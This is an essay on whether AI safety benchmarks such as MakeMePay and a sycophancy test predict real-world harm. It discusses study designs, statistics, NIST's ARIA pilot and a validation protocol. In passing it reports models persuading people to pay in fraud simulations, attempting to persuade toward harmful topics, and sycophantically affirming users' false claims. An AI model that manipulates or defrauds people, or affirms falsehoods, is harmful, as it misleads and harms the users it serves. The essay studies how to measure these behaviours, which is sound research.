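Checking a persuasion test against real fraud requires conversations in which fraud happens. Chatbot companies hold those conversations and have good reason to keep them private. Public collections such as WildChat can partly replace company data for studying ordinary chats, but they probably contain little fraud, since fraudsters are unlikely to agree to have their chats published.

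Outsiders therefore depend on what the companies choose to report. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, for instance, estimates that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times more often than others use it to carry them out. Nobody outside OpenAI can check that estimate against the logs. The logs also cover only the chat itself, so if a fraudster has a chatbot write a message and then sends it by text, even the chatbot's developer won't learn whether the victim paid.

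Researchers who have the data must still agree on which outcome to use, and the choice can change which model ranks first. In MakeMePay, GPT-4.5 got payments most often, by asking for just $2 or $3, but OpenAI's deep research model got the most money. A bank that refunds victims would care most about the total lost, while a police force might care more about the number of victims. A validation study could find that the test predicts one of these outcomes but not the other.

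The difficulty is greater for tests of broad abilities. About seven in ten of the benchmarks in Bean's review were meant to measure a general capability, such as reasoning, rather than performance in a specific application. Reasoning has no single outcome in real use to compare scores with. Anyone validating a reasoning benchmark would have to pick one, perhaps success at filling in tax forms, and critics could fairly object that it covers only a small part of reasoning.

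### Cost, ethics and time

Measuring persuasion directly can require thousands of participants and paid experts, whereas MakeMePay needs no human participants. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders, including debating champions and professional canvassers, in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. They paid the canvassers £140 an hour and the debaters £30 an hour plus bonuses.

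Such costs push researchers back towards simulation. Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026) call human studies "often costly and noisy" in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*. They have language models follow equations from psychology and economics that describe how people revise their beliefs. Small models trained against a variety of these simulated decision-makers were 2.5% to 12% more persuasive than those trained against perfectly rational ones, even when the target was GPT-5-mini. Because GPT-5-mini is also a language model, the result doesn't show whether the training would help with people.

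The most direct study would be unethical, because researchers would have to let a model defraud people to find out whether a test predicts fraud. Fan and colleagues used pretend money instead. Hackenburg and colleagues used real money but an honest cause. They found that AI was more than three times as effective as the canvassers at raising donations to Save the Children.

However, a model's success at soliciting donations may be a poor proxy for its success at fraud. Fan and colleagues also ran a charity scenario with pretend money and a persuader built on the same model. After they controlled for participants' backgrounds, the odds that someone paid in MakeMePay were 0.15 times the odds in the charity scenario. A donation rate would therefore greatly overestimate how often the same model succeeds as a con artist, and ranking models by donation rate might also produce a different order.

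Each additional model makes a human study more expensive, so most studies cover only a few. TakeOverBench's *Persuasion & manipulation*, a web page that tracks persuasion scores, notes that studies with people often don't compare several models. Hackenburg and colleagues used six in their experiments on political attitudes, but with six models, even a correlation of 0.8 between test scores and results with people could be due to chance.

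Developers may also replace a model before anyone can use the results. OpenAI (2025) published its system card for o3 in April 2025, and the online version now carries a notice that the system is no longer in production. The study in which o3 persuaded people dates from February 2026. Developers can also easily answer unwelcome findings by saying that they have retired the tested model. OpenAI answered the Oxford trial this way and claimed that newer models are better. Checking that claim would take another trial, and OpenAI could give the same answer again.

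### Incentives

Researchers and companies also have little to gain from a validation study. A researcher can write a new benchmark, run it on a dozen models and publish the results without recruiting participants. Checking the benchmark against real use takes much longer, and a poor result would count against the researcher's own work. A company can quote a high score at a product launch whether or not anyone has validated the test.

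This account is plausible, but we have little direct evidence of how much incentives matter. *EvalSafetyGap* cites a review for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre that lists misaligned incentives and gaming among nine systemic problems with AI benchmarks. The list is informed opinion, and nobody has measured how many validation studies researchers would run if journals or customers demanded them.

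Tests can also spread without validation because other people already use them. TakeOverBench tracks MakeMeSay, a related OpenAI test in which one model tries to make another say a secret codeword. The site chose the test primarily because OpenAI had adopted it. It acknowledges that persuading models might be qualitatively different from persuading people, and it calls for regular tests with people. Reusing data can also carry one unchecked assumption into many tests. In Bean's review, 42.6% of the benchmarks reused data from existing ones.

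### Models that never reach users

Using a safety test to decide which models to release can also remove the evidence needed to check the test. When GPT-4.5 came out, OpenAI's rule allowed it to deploy only models rated "medium" risk or lower after safety measures. If the rule works as intended, nobody sees how a model with a "high" rating affects users.

Suppose a developer with such a rule tests 20 models, withholds 8 and releases 12, one of which causes serious harm. The developer then knows that the test missed one dangerous model, but not how many of the 8 withheld models would have been dangerous. Its records would look the same whether the test had prevented 8 harmful releases or needlessly blocked 8 useful products.

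Fixing a model before release can also prevent its test scores from being checked against real use. Before OpenAI added safety measures, GPT-4.5 scored 59% on detailed questions about one stage of making a biological weapon and 28% on another. Afterwards it scored 0% on every stage because it refused to answer. Users received only the version that refuses, so data from ordinary use can't show how dangerous the earlier version would have been.

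Fixing a problem can even make the accurate test that found it look wrong. Suppose a test finds dangerous advice about drug doses in 5% of a model's replies. The developer then retrains the model, and the rate after release is 0.1%. Anyone who compares these two figures will conclude that the test exaggerated the danger fifty-fold. The rate after release should be compared with the released version's test score, but developers don't always publish scores for both versions.

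### The case for using unvalidated tests

Some tests don't need validation against real use because nobody uses them to predict it. Mook's defence of artificial experiments applies to stress tests, which are meant to find what can happen rather than how often it happens.

*Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* applies similar reasoning to persuasion. Its test measures whether a model tries to talk someone into something harmful, not whether it succeeds. This avoids experiments on people and doesn't depend on a simulated person changing its mind realistically. The researchers add that for the most serious crimes, even a low success rate could do great harm. The argument is sound as long as the conclusion is only about the model's willingness to persuade.

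MakeMePay doesn't qualify for this defence, because a payment is an outcome and the test shows only that a language model will make one. OpenAI also used its persuasion tests for more than finding out what can happen. GPT-4.5's results contributed to its "medium" rating for persuasion, which counted towards whether OpenAI could release the model. Using the results this way makes sense only if models with higher scores are more dangerous to people, which is a claim about criterion validity.

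OpenAI describes its results as probable lower bounds on what a model can do, since better tools or prompts might raise them. That is reasonable for a hacking exercise, where breaking into a system shows that the model is able to do it. But 57% is not a lower bound on how often people would pay, because people may be harder to fool than GPT-4o.

A second defence is that benchmarks exist to compare research methods. A researcher who has trained the same model in two ways needs a common test and may not care what users do. GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic word problems, works well for this. Bean and his co-authors judge it a generally valid measure of performance on such problems and object mainly when people treat the results as evidence of general logical reasoning.

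This defence holds as long as the conclusions are only about the benchmark. But researchers usually adopt the winning method because they predict it will work elsewhere too. The review gives the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that pupils take without calculators. Its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a good score wouldn't predict how well a model handles larger ones. A training method could produce the best AIME scores and still be the wrong choice for an accountant's chatbot. If a whole field uses the same benchmark, many researchers may make the same mistake.

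The most practical objection to checking a test against real use is that the results go out of date, because a careful field study of last year's model may reveal little about this year's. The problem is real, but it is an equally strong reason not to trust the test. If experience with earlier models doesn't carry over, nobody has grounds for believing that a good score means the new model is safe.

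Some of the evidence probably carries over to later models. Researchers can check whether the relation between test and outcome holds across several releases, as OpenAI did with its replayed conversations. Findings about people may also last longer than findings about models. A patient who forgets to tell one chatbot where the pain is will probably forget to tell the next one, although a better chatbot may ask.

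### Persuasion in OpenAI's current policy

OpenAI has since stopped using persuasion scores to decide on releases under its main safety policy. That policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), was updated less than two months after the GPT-4.5 card and tracks three areas of dangerous capability, which don't include persuasion. According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI now handles persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

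The change makes validation easier in one respect, because a highly persuasive model can now reach users, where its effects can be observed. But OpenAI has less reason to pay for a validation study when no release depends on the score. Its misuse investigations can't replace such a study, because they cover only the cases it detects, and the most skilful fraud may be the hardest to detect.

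## Study designs that would establish validity

No single study can check every step between a test score and an effect on people. The six designs below each check some of the steps, at very different costs.

| Design | What it compares | Step it checks | What it can't show | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same items in test and product | One model's answers to identical prompts, with and without the product around it | From the bare model to the product | How people word their own requests | Paying a few hundred account holders |
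| Scores against real conversations | Each model's score and its failure rate in company logs or donated chats | From the test to real use, all at once | Which step failed, or whether anyone came to harm | Access to conversations, and grading them |
| Registered forecasts | A rate published before release and the rate measured afterwards | From the test to real use, for a model nobody has used yet | Effects on people | Little beyond the grading |
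| Random assignment to several models | Models' scores and the results of the people who got each model | From the test to what people achieve | What people would do outside the study | Thousands of participants |
| Staged rollout | Users who have an update and users still waiting for it | Whether a change in score goes with a change in outcome | How the versions that the company withheld would have done | Low for the company, but outsiders can't do it |
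| Linked follow-up | Conversations and later records, such as exam results | From the reply to a lasting effect | Cause, unless chance decided who got which model | Months or years, and consent to link records |

### The same questions in the test and the product

Wang and colleagues tested personalisation in the own accounts of 800 participants, who all got the same 13 prompts. They used so few because people had dropped out of longer surveys in pilot tests, and a field test of a whole benchmark would have cost too much.

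A less demanding field test could give each person a different set of 13 questions. The 400 users of each product would then supply 5,200 answers, or about ten for each of the 514 MMLU questions that Wang and colleagues ran with simulated users. That would be enough to estimate the model's average score in each product to within roughly one percentage point, as long as the answers from one person are nearly independent of each other. Researchers could have a random half of the participants switch off their stored history to find out how much of any difference comes from memory.

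### Real conversations and registered forecasts

Different people choose different models, which complicates comparisons between test scores and real conversations. Suppose programmers prefer model A and schoolchildren prefer model B. Schoolchildren probably say more things that are false, so B will agree with more falsehoods per conversation even if the two models are equally sycophantic. Counting failures per false claim removes part of this problem. Randomly assigning users to models removes more of it, because the users of A and B then differ only by chance.

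People who donate their conversations can also leave out the chats that embarrass them, and those may be the ones where the model's behaviour mattered most.

A forecast is more convincing if the forecaster registers it before anyone knows the outcome, as OpenAI did internally for GPT-5.4. Suppose a developer has ten tests that predict the direction of change no better than a coin toss. Over four releases, each test has a 1 in 16 chance of being right every time. The chance that at least one of the ten has a perfect record is 1 − (15/16)¹⁰, or about 48%. A developer who looks back and reports only that test will seem to have found a good predictor. Registration prevents this if the developer specifies the test, the grading instructions and the rule for success.

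### Comparing one model with none

A trial that compares one model with no model can show whether access helps, but it can't validate a benchmark's ranking of models, because it includes only one benchmark score. Suppose a model scores 80 and raises the share of people who solve a problem from 40% to 50%. The trial gives no basis for predicting whether a model that scores 90 would raise the share to 55% or lower it to 35%. Adding a second model doesn't help much, because a benchmark would rank two models correctly half the time by chance.

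The group without a model is still worth including because it shows whether people do better with a search engine than with any of the models, as they did at naming conditions in the Oxford trial. If they do, a correct ranking of the models is of little use to them.

In a study that ranks models, the number of models matters more than the number of users. Suppose about half of all users succeed at a task and the models' true success rates have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. With 400 users per model, each measured rate has a standard error of 2.5 points, which gives a reliability of 25/(25 + 6.25), or 0.8. Twelve models would require 4,800 users. At the $12 an hour that Wang and colleagues paid, 4,800 twenty-minute sessions would cost $19,200 before platform fees.

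The same 4,800 people would usually give better evidence if they were spread over 24 models instead of 12. If the true correlation between score and success is 0.8 and the test itself has no error, the expected correlation is 0.72 with 12 models and 0.65 with 24. But on Fisher's scale, the expected correlation is 2.7 standard errors above zero with 12 models and 3.6 with 24. The difficulty is finding 24 models that people might really choose between and that don't all come from a few families.

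Companies can get some of this evidence from releases they already planned. A company might give an update to a random 5% of users two weeks before everyone else. The early group has to be random because people who volunteer for new versions tend to be enthusiasts. Each rollout then tests whether a better score predicts a better outcome. One correct prediction could easily be luck, but coin tosses would get at least 15 of 20 right only about 2% of the time. The company also has to measure something besides approval, or it will repeat the mistake of the GPT-4o update.

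### Following people afterwards

An outcome measured soon after a conversation may not match the one people care about. In *Knowledge without Wisdom*, Hardy and Kim (2026) had 16 language models read transcripts of primary school mathematics lessons and rate seven aspects of the teaching. Trained experts had already rated the same lessons from video. The dataset also records how much each teacher's pupils learned over the year, compared with what their earlier results and circumstances would predict.

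The models that agreed more with the experts didn't agree more with the pupils' progress, and in many cases agreed less. A school that chose a model for its agreement with experts could therefore have picked one that preferred lessons from which pupils learned less. The choice of model and prompt reliably accounted for only 15% of the error, so switching models wouldn't have helped much. Taking a vote among models reduced agreement with the pupils' progress.

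No teacher or pupil used a model in this study, so it can't show what AI feedback does to learning. The measure of progress is also noisy and covers a teacher's whole year, while each transcript covers part of one lesson, so even an excellent judge of teaching would show a weak correlation. Hardy and Kim dealt with this by comparing the models with other predictors of progress, such as a teacher's years of experience.

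Researchers could use linked follow-up on a chatbot by randomly assigning students to one of several models for a term and, with their consent, obtaining their exam results. Without random assignment, if careful students preferred one model, it would appear to have made them careful.

### Separating the trait from the method

Two tests can agree because they measure the same trait or because they use the same method. In 1959, the psychologists Campbell and Fiske proposed the multitrait-multimethod matrix to separate these two explanations. Researchers measure several traits, each by several methods, and correlate all the measures with one another. A valid measure should correlate more with other measures of its own trait than with measures of other traits that use the same method.

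For the question of real use, graded conversations can serve as one of the methods. Here are some invented correlations across 30 models:

| Measures | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy in a multiple-choice test and in real conversations | 0.30 |
| Invented sources in a multiple-choice test and in real conversations | 0.35 |
| Sycophancy in real conversations and invented sources in real conversations | 0.25 |
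| Sycophancy in the test and invented sources in real conversations | 0.28 |
| Sycophancy in the test and invented sources in the test | 0.70 |

The sycophancy test's scores probably reflect skill at multiple choice, or general quality, more than anything specific to sycophancy. They predict invented sources almost as well as they predict sycophancy, and they correlate most strongly with scores on another multiple-choice test. A researcher who computed only the 0.30 correlation would instead report modest validity for the test.

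Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, found something like this in real benchmarks. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, dropped eight benchmarks that barely separated the models or had formatting problems, and compared how the rest ranked the models. Among benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal, sharing a scoring format predicted agreement between rankings about twice as strongly as sharing a concept did. When the researchers sorted the benchmarks only by whether an AI judge graded them, sharing a concept no longer predicted agreement.

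One example is BBQ, often the only bias benchmark that companies report for a new commercial model. In a typical item, the model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together and must then say who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model might answer "John" because it is prejudiced or because it reasons badly. BBQ's accuracy scores correlated more with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks.

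These results are still open to doubt, partly because Desai and colleagues didn't control for general ability. They also point out that safety benchmarks may agree weakly because "bias" or "refusal" covers several properties, not because the benchmarks are badly made. The study used only tests, so it has no equivalent of the rows for real conversations in the table above.

The methods in the matrix have to be substantially different. Contreras built a matrix for his 25 models by correlating his own questionnaire with a standard Big Five questionnaire, but a model that tends to agree with statements will do so on both.

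### Variation from items, users and graders

A validation study has to decide how many items to use and how many people to recruit. Generalisability theory, which comes from educational testing, splits the variation in scores by source and works out how much each source would matter in a larger study. Suppose every user talks to every model about every item. The reliability of the differences between models is then

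*V*(models) / [*V*(models) + *V*(model × item)/*n*(items) + *V*(model × user)/*n*(users) + *V*(rest)/(*n*(items) × *n*(users))].

*V*(models) is the variance of the models' true averages. The "model × user" term is large when different users would rank the models differently, and "model × item" is the same thing for items. With invented variances of 4, 40, 60 and 600, in the order of the formula, the reliability comes out as follows:

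| Users | Items | Conversations per model | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 0.36 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 0.40 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 0.79 |

With only ten users, multiplying the items by ten hardly helps, because the user term stays at 60/10 regardless of the number of items. Spreading the same 10,000 conversations across more users nearly doubles the reliability. If each person uses only one model, as in most trials, general differences between people also add to the error, so the study needs even more people.

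Anand (2026) shows in *Ask Which, Not How Good* that the same limit applies to AI judges. He analysed 350,000 judgements of 42 systems, built from 14 models with three prompt set-ups each. With a panel of nine judges, including a deliberately weak one, he estimated that the reliability of a single judge's scores on questions from MT-Bench, a set of chat prompts, can't exceed about 0.60, even with infinitely many questions. With the six current models alone, the limit rises to 0.80, so it depends heavily on which judges a researcher would consider using.

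Having judges pick the better of two answers, instead of scoring each answer from 0 to 5, raised the limit to 0.99, a bigger improvement than adding judges. However, an answer won 8.6 percentage points more often when the judge saw it first, so researchers need to show each pair in both orders.

Researchers can estimate the variances for their own study from a pilot. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) recommends running a small pilot that varies whatever will vary in deployment, then calculating how many items, prompt wordings and repeats the full study needs. The accuracy of this calculation depends on how well the pilot represents deployment. If every pilot user is a student, for example, the estimated variance between users will probably be too small.

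### Counting rare failures

Rare failures need much larger samples. Suppose one model fails in 10 of every 100,000 turns and another in 15, where a turn is one reply from the model. A researcher wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. For small rates, the number of turns needed per model is approximately

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*p*₁ + *p*₂) / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²,

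where 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. This gives 7.84 × 0.00025 / 0.00005², or 784,000 turns. In a sample of that size, the researcher would expect about 78 failures from the better model and 118 from the worse one.

At a minute per turn, a person would need about 13,000 hours to read one model's share, so an AI grader has to do most of the reading while people check a sample of the turns it flags and the turns it passes. The formula also assumes that turns are independent. If the researcher takes five turns from each conversation and their outcomes correlate at 0.1, the sample has to be 1 + 4 × 0.1 = 1.4 times as large, or about 1.1 million turns. Common failures are far easier to study, because distinguishing a 10% rate from a 15% rate takes only about 680 turns per model.

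Researchers can save some of this work by sampling more heavily where failures are likely, which statisticians call stratified sampling. Suppose a filter picks out the riskiest 1% of traffic, where the failure rate is 2%, and the rate in the other 99% is 0.01%. The overall rate is

0.01 × 2% + 0.99 × 0.01% = 0.0299%,

or about 30 per 100,000. Two-thirds of all failures come from the risky 1%.

A team that grades 5,000 turns from each part should find about 100 failures in the risky part and perhaps one or none in the rest. Dividing total failures by total turns graded would give about 1,000 per 100,000, more than 30 times the true rate. The team has to weight each part's failure rate by its share of traffic, as in the calculation above.

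The most precise split puts about 12% of the sample in the risky part. An even split is less precise, even with the right weights, because there is a 61% chance that its 5,000 ordinary turns contain no failure, in which case the estimate will be near 20 per 100,000 instead of 30. With 10,000 turns, the 12% split reduces the standard error from 17 per 100,000, for a simple random sample, to 11. This is as precise as a simple random sample 2.3 times the size, but a large sample is still needed.

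### From old models to new ones

A relation between scores and outcomes can disappear when developers start training on material like the test. Suppose that among older models, the rate of sycophancy in real use was always twice the rate in the test. A developer then trains its next model on prompts like those in the test, and the test rate falls from 6% to 1%. The old relation would predict a fall in the real rate from 12% to 2%, but it falls only to 10%.

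To test whether a prediction rule holds for new models, researchers should fit it to models released before some date, predict the outcomes for later ones, and move the date forward as new models appear. Researchers often fit a rule to a random half of their data and try it on the other half, but that wouldn't reliably show whether the rule fails on newer models, because both halves would contain old and new ones.

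In a related check on their benchmarks, Desai and colleagues repeated their analysis separately on 27 models released before October 2024 and 26 released after, and the main patterns held in both groups. This is some evidence that relations between tests can last more than one generation of models. Relations between tests and real use may not last as long, since people also change how they use a better model.

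### NIST's ARIA programme

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American government's measurement agency, tests the same applications in three ways through its Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme. In model testing, an application answers fixed prompts. In red teaming, people try to make it break its rules. In field testing, people use it roughly as they might in ordinary life. NIST's *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024) proposed to trace the same tasks across all three. *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) explains that red teaming and field testing belong together because red teaming finds failures and field testing shows how far they extend into regular use.

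*Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) reports that five organisations submitted seven applications to the pilot. The three tasks were describing a television series without spoilers, planning a meal and planning a trip. *Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) reports 19 field testers and 51 red teamers. Field testers could chat for as long as they liked and then filled in a questionnaire. Trained annotators judged the dialogues. The team combined the results into risk scores from 0 to 10, where higher is worse. NIST (2025) published the scores of three applications.

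| Application | Model testing | Red teaming | Field testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trip planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| Television guide | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

NIST warns against comparing the applications with one another, because each did a different task. But the table shows that the fixed prompts and the field test could give very different impressions of the same application. The meal planner looked much riskier with fixed prompts than with people, while the other two applications looked safer with fixed prompts.

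Greenberg and colleagues suggest three explanations for the meal planner's results. The users may have missed problems that the annotators noticed, the model may handle single automated prompts badly, or the fixed prompts may not resemble the way people plan meals. The published scores suggest that the first is not the main cause. Annotators, not users, answered five of the same questions about both kinds of dialogue, and their scores averaged 6.30 for the fixed prompts and 2.84 for the field test.

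The prompts make the third explanation plausible. All eight were part of one plan for Fourth of July hamburgers and hot dogs, and they included a nut allergy, a coeliac guest and a request for meat "the more raw, the better". Field testers asked about meals of their own choosing. The sample of fixed prompts was also small, so a few bad replies could have produced much of the difference.

The pilot showed that one team can run all three kinds of test on the same application and score them on a common scale. It couldn't show whether model testing predicts field results, because testing that would take perhaps 20 applications doing the same task. Its field testers were also following instructions, so they were more like participants in an experiment than real users. NIST hopes that larger field tests will show how often using an AI system helps or harms people, and which people.

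### A protocol for validating the sycophancy test

Suppose a company runs a chat app that offers 20 models from ten developers. It wants to know whether it can use the hypothetical sycophancy test from the first section, with its 200 false statements, to decide which models to recommend. One study that would settle this could run as follows.

The company first registers its claim on a public website. The claim is that models that go along with fewer falsehoods in the test also go along with fewer of the falsehoods users state, and it covers only adults using this app in English. The company then runs the test on all 20 models inside the app and registers the scores before the study begins.

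The criterion is the share of users' false claims that a model affirms or builds on and doesn't correct by the end of the conversation. It covers only claims that a grader can check against a reference work, which excludes opinions and private matters.

Volunteers agree to let the app choose their model for two weeks without being told which one they have. The app assigns them at random, using only models that are already publicly available. An AI screener then flags possible false claims in the volunteers' messages. It isn't given the models' replies, so it can't select cases because a model did badly. The study uses one confirmed false claim per person and 400 per model, or 8,000 across 20 models. If one volunteer in five makes such a claim, the study needs 40,000 volunteers. Graders also read a random sample of the messages the screener didn't flag and report how many false claims it missed.

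With 400 claims and a real rate near 10%, each model's measured rate has a standard error of 1.5 percentage points. If the true rates have a standard deviation of 4 points, the reliability of the criterion is 16/(16 + 2.25), or about 0.88.

Two people grade each conversation independently, and a third settles disagreements. The graders don't know the test scores, and software removes the models' names. Since a model's style can reveal which one it is, the graders also guess which model they are reading, and the company publishes how often they are right. At six minutes per conversation, the two main graders' work takes 1,600 hours and costs $48,000 at $30 an hour.

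The test has to predict better than a simple baseline, which estimates each model's rate from its release date and its score on a general capability benchmark. The analysts fit one rule to the 12 oldest models using only those two predictors, and a second rule that adds the sycophancy score. They use both rules to predict the rates of the eight newest models. The test passes this part if adding the sycophancy score reduces the average prediction error by at least a fifth.

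The test also has to rank the models well. The registered threshold is a 95% interval for the correlation that lies entirely above 0.3, which with 20 models requires an observed correlation of at least about 0.66. The test fails if the whole interval lies below 0.6, which happens when the observed correlation is under about 0.21. The company has agreed in advance to call anything in between inconclusive. If the expected correlation is 0.8, the test will clear the threshold about nine times in ten, and if it is 0.7, about six times in ten. Those chances will be somewhat lower in practice, because models from the same developer aren't independent.

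A second part of the study measures what people believe afterwards. If someone told the model that antibiotics cure colds, the app asks them a week later which of four illnesses antibiotics can treat. The app then shows everyone the correct answer, and the analysts compare the share of right answers across models. Many people won't reply, so this result is less certain and the company registers it as secondary. If a false claim could cause serious harm, such as a wrong drug dose, the app shows a correction immediately, and graders judge only what the model itself wrote.

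Volunteers can withdraw any conversation before a grader sees it. Software removes names, addresses and account details, and graders work on a system that doesn't let them copy text. The company deletes the conversations 90 days after the analysis and publishes only counts for each model, including how many conversations volunteers withdrew, since those may be the most sensitive.

The company treats the result as valid for 12 months after the last conversation, though that period is a guess. The result expires sooner if a developer admits to training on the test or if the app changes how it uses memory. Whenever the company adds a new model to the app, it collects another 400 false claims and checks whether the model's rate falls within the range predicted from its test score. After two misses in a row, the company stops using the test for recommendations until it has repeated the study.
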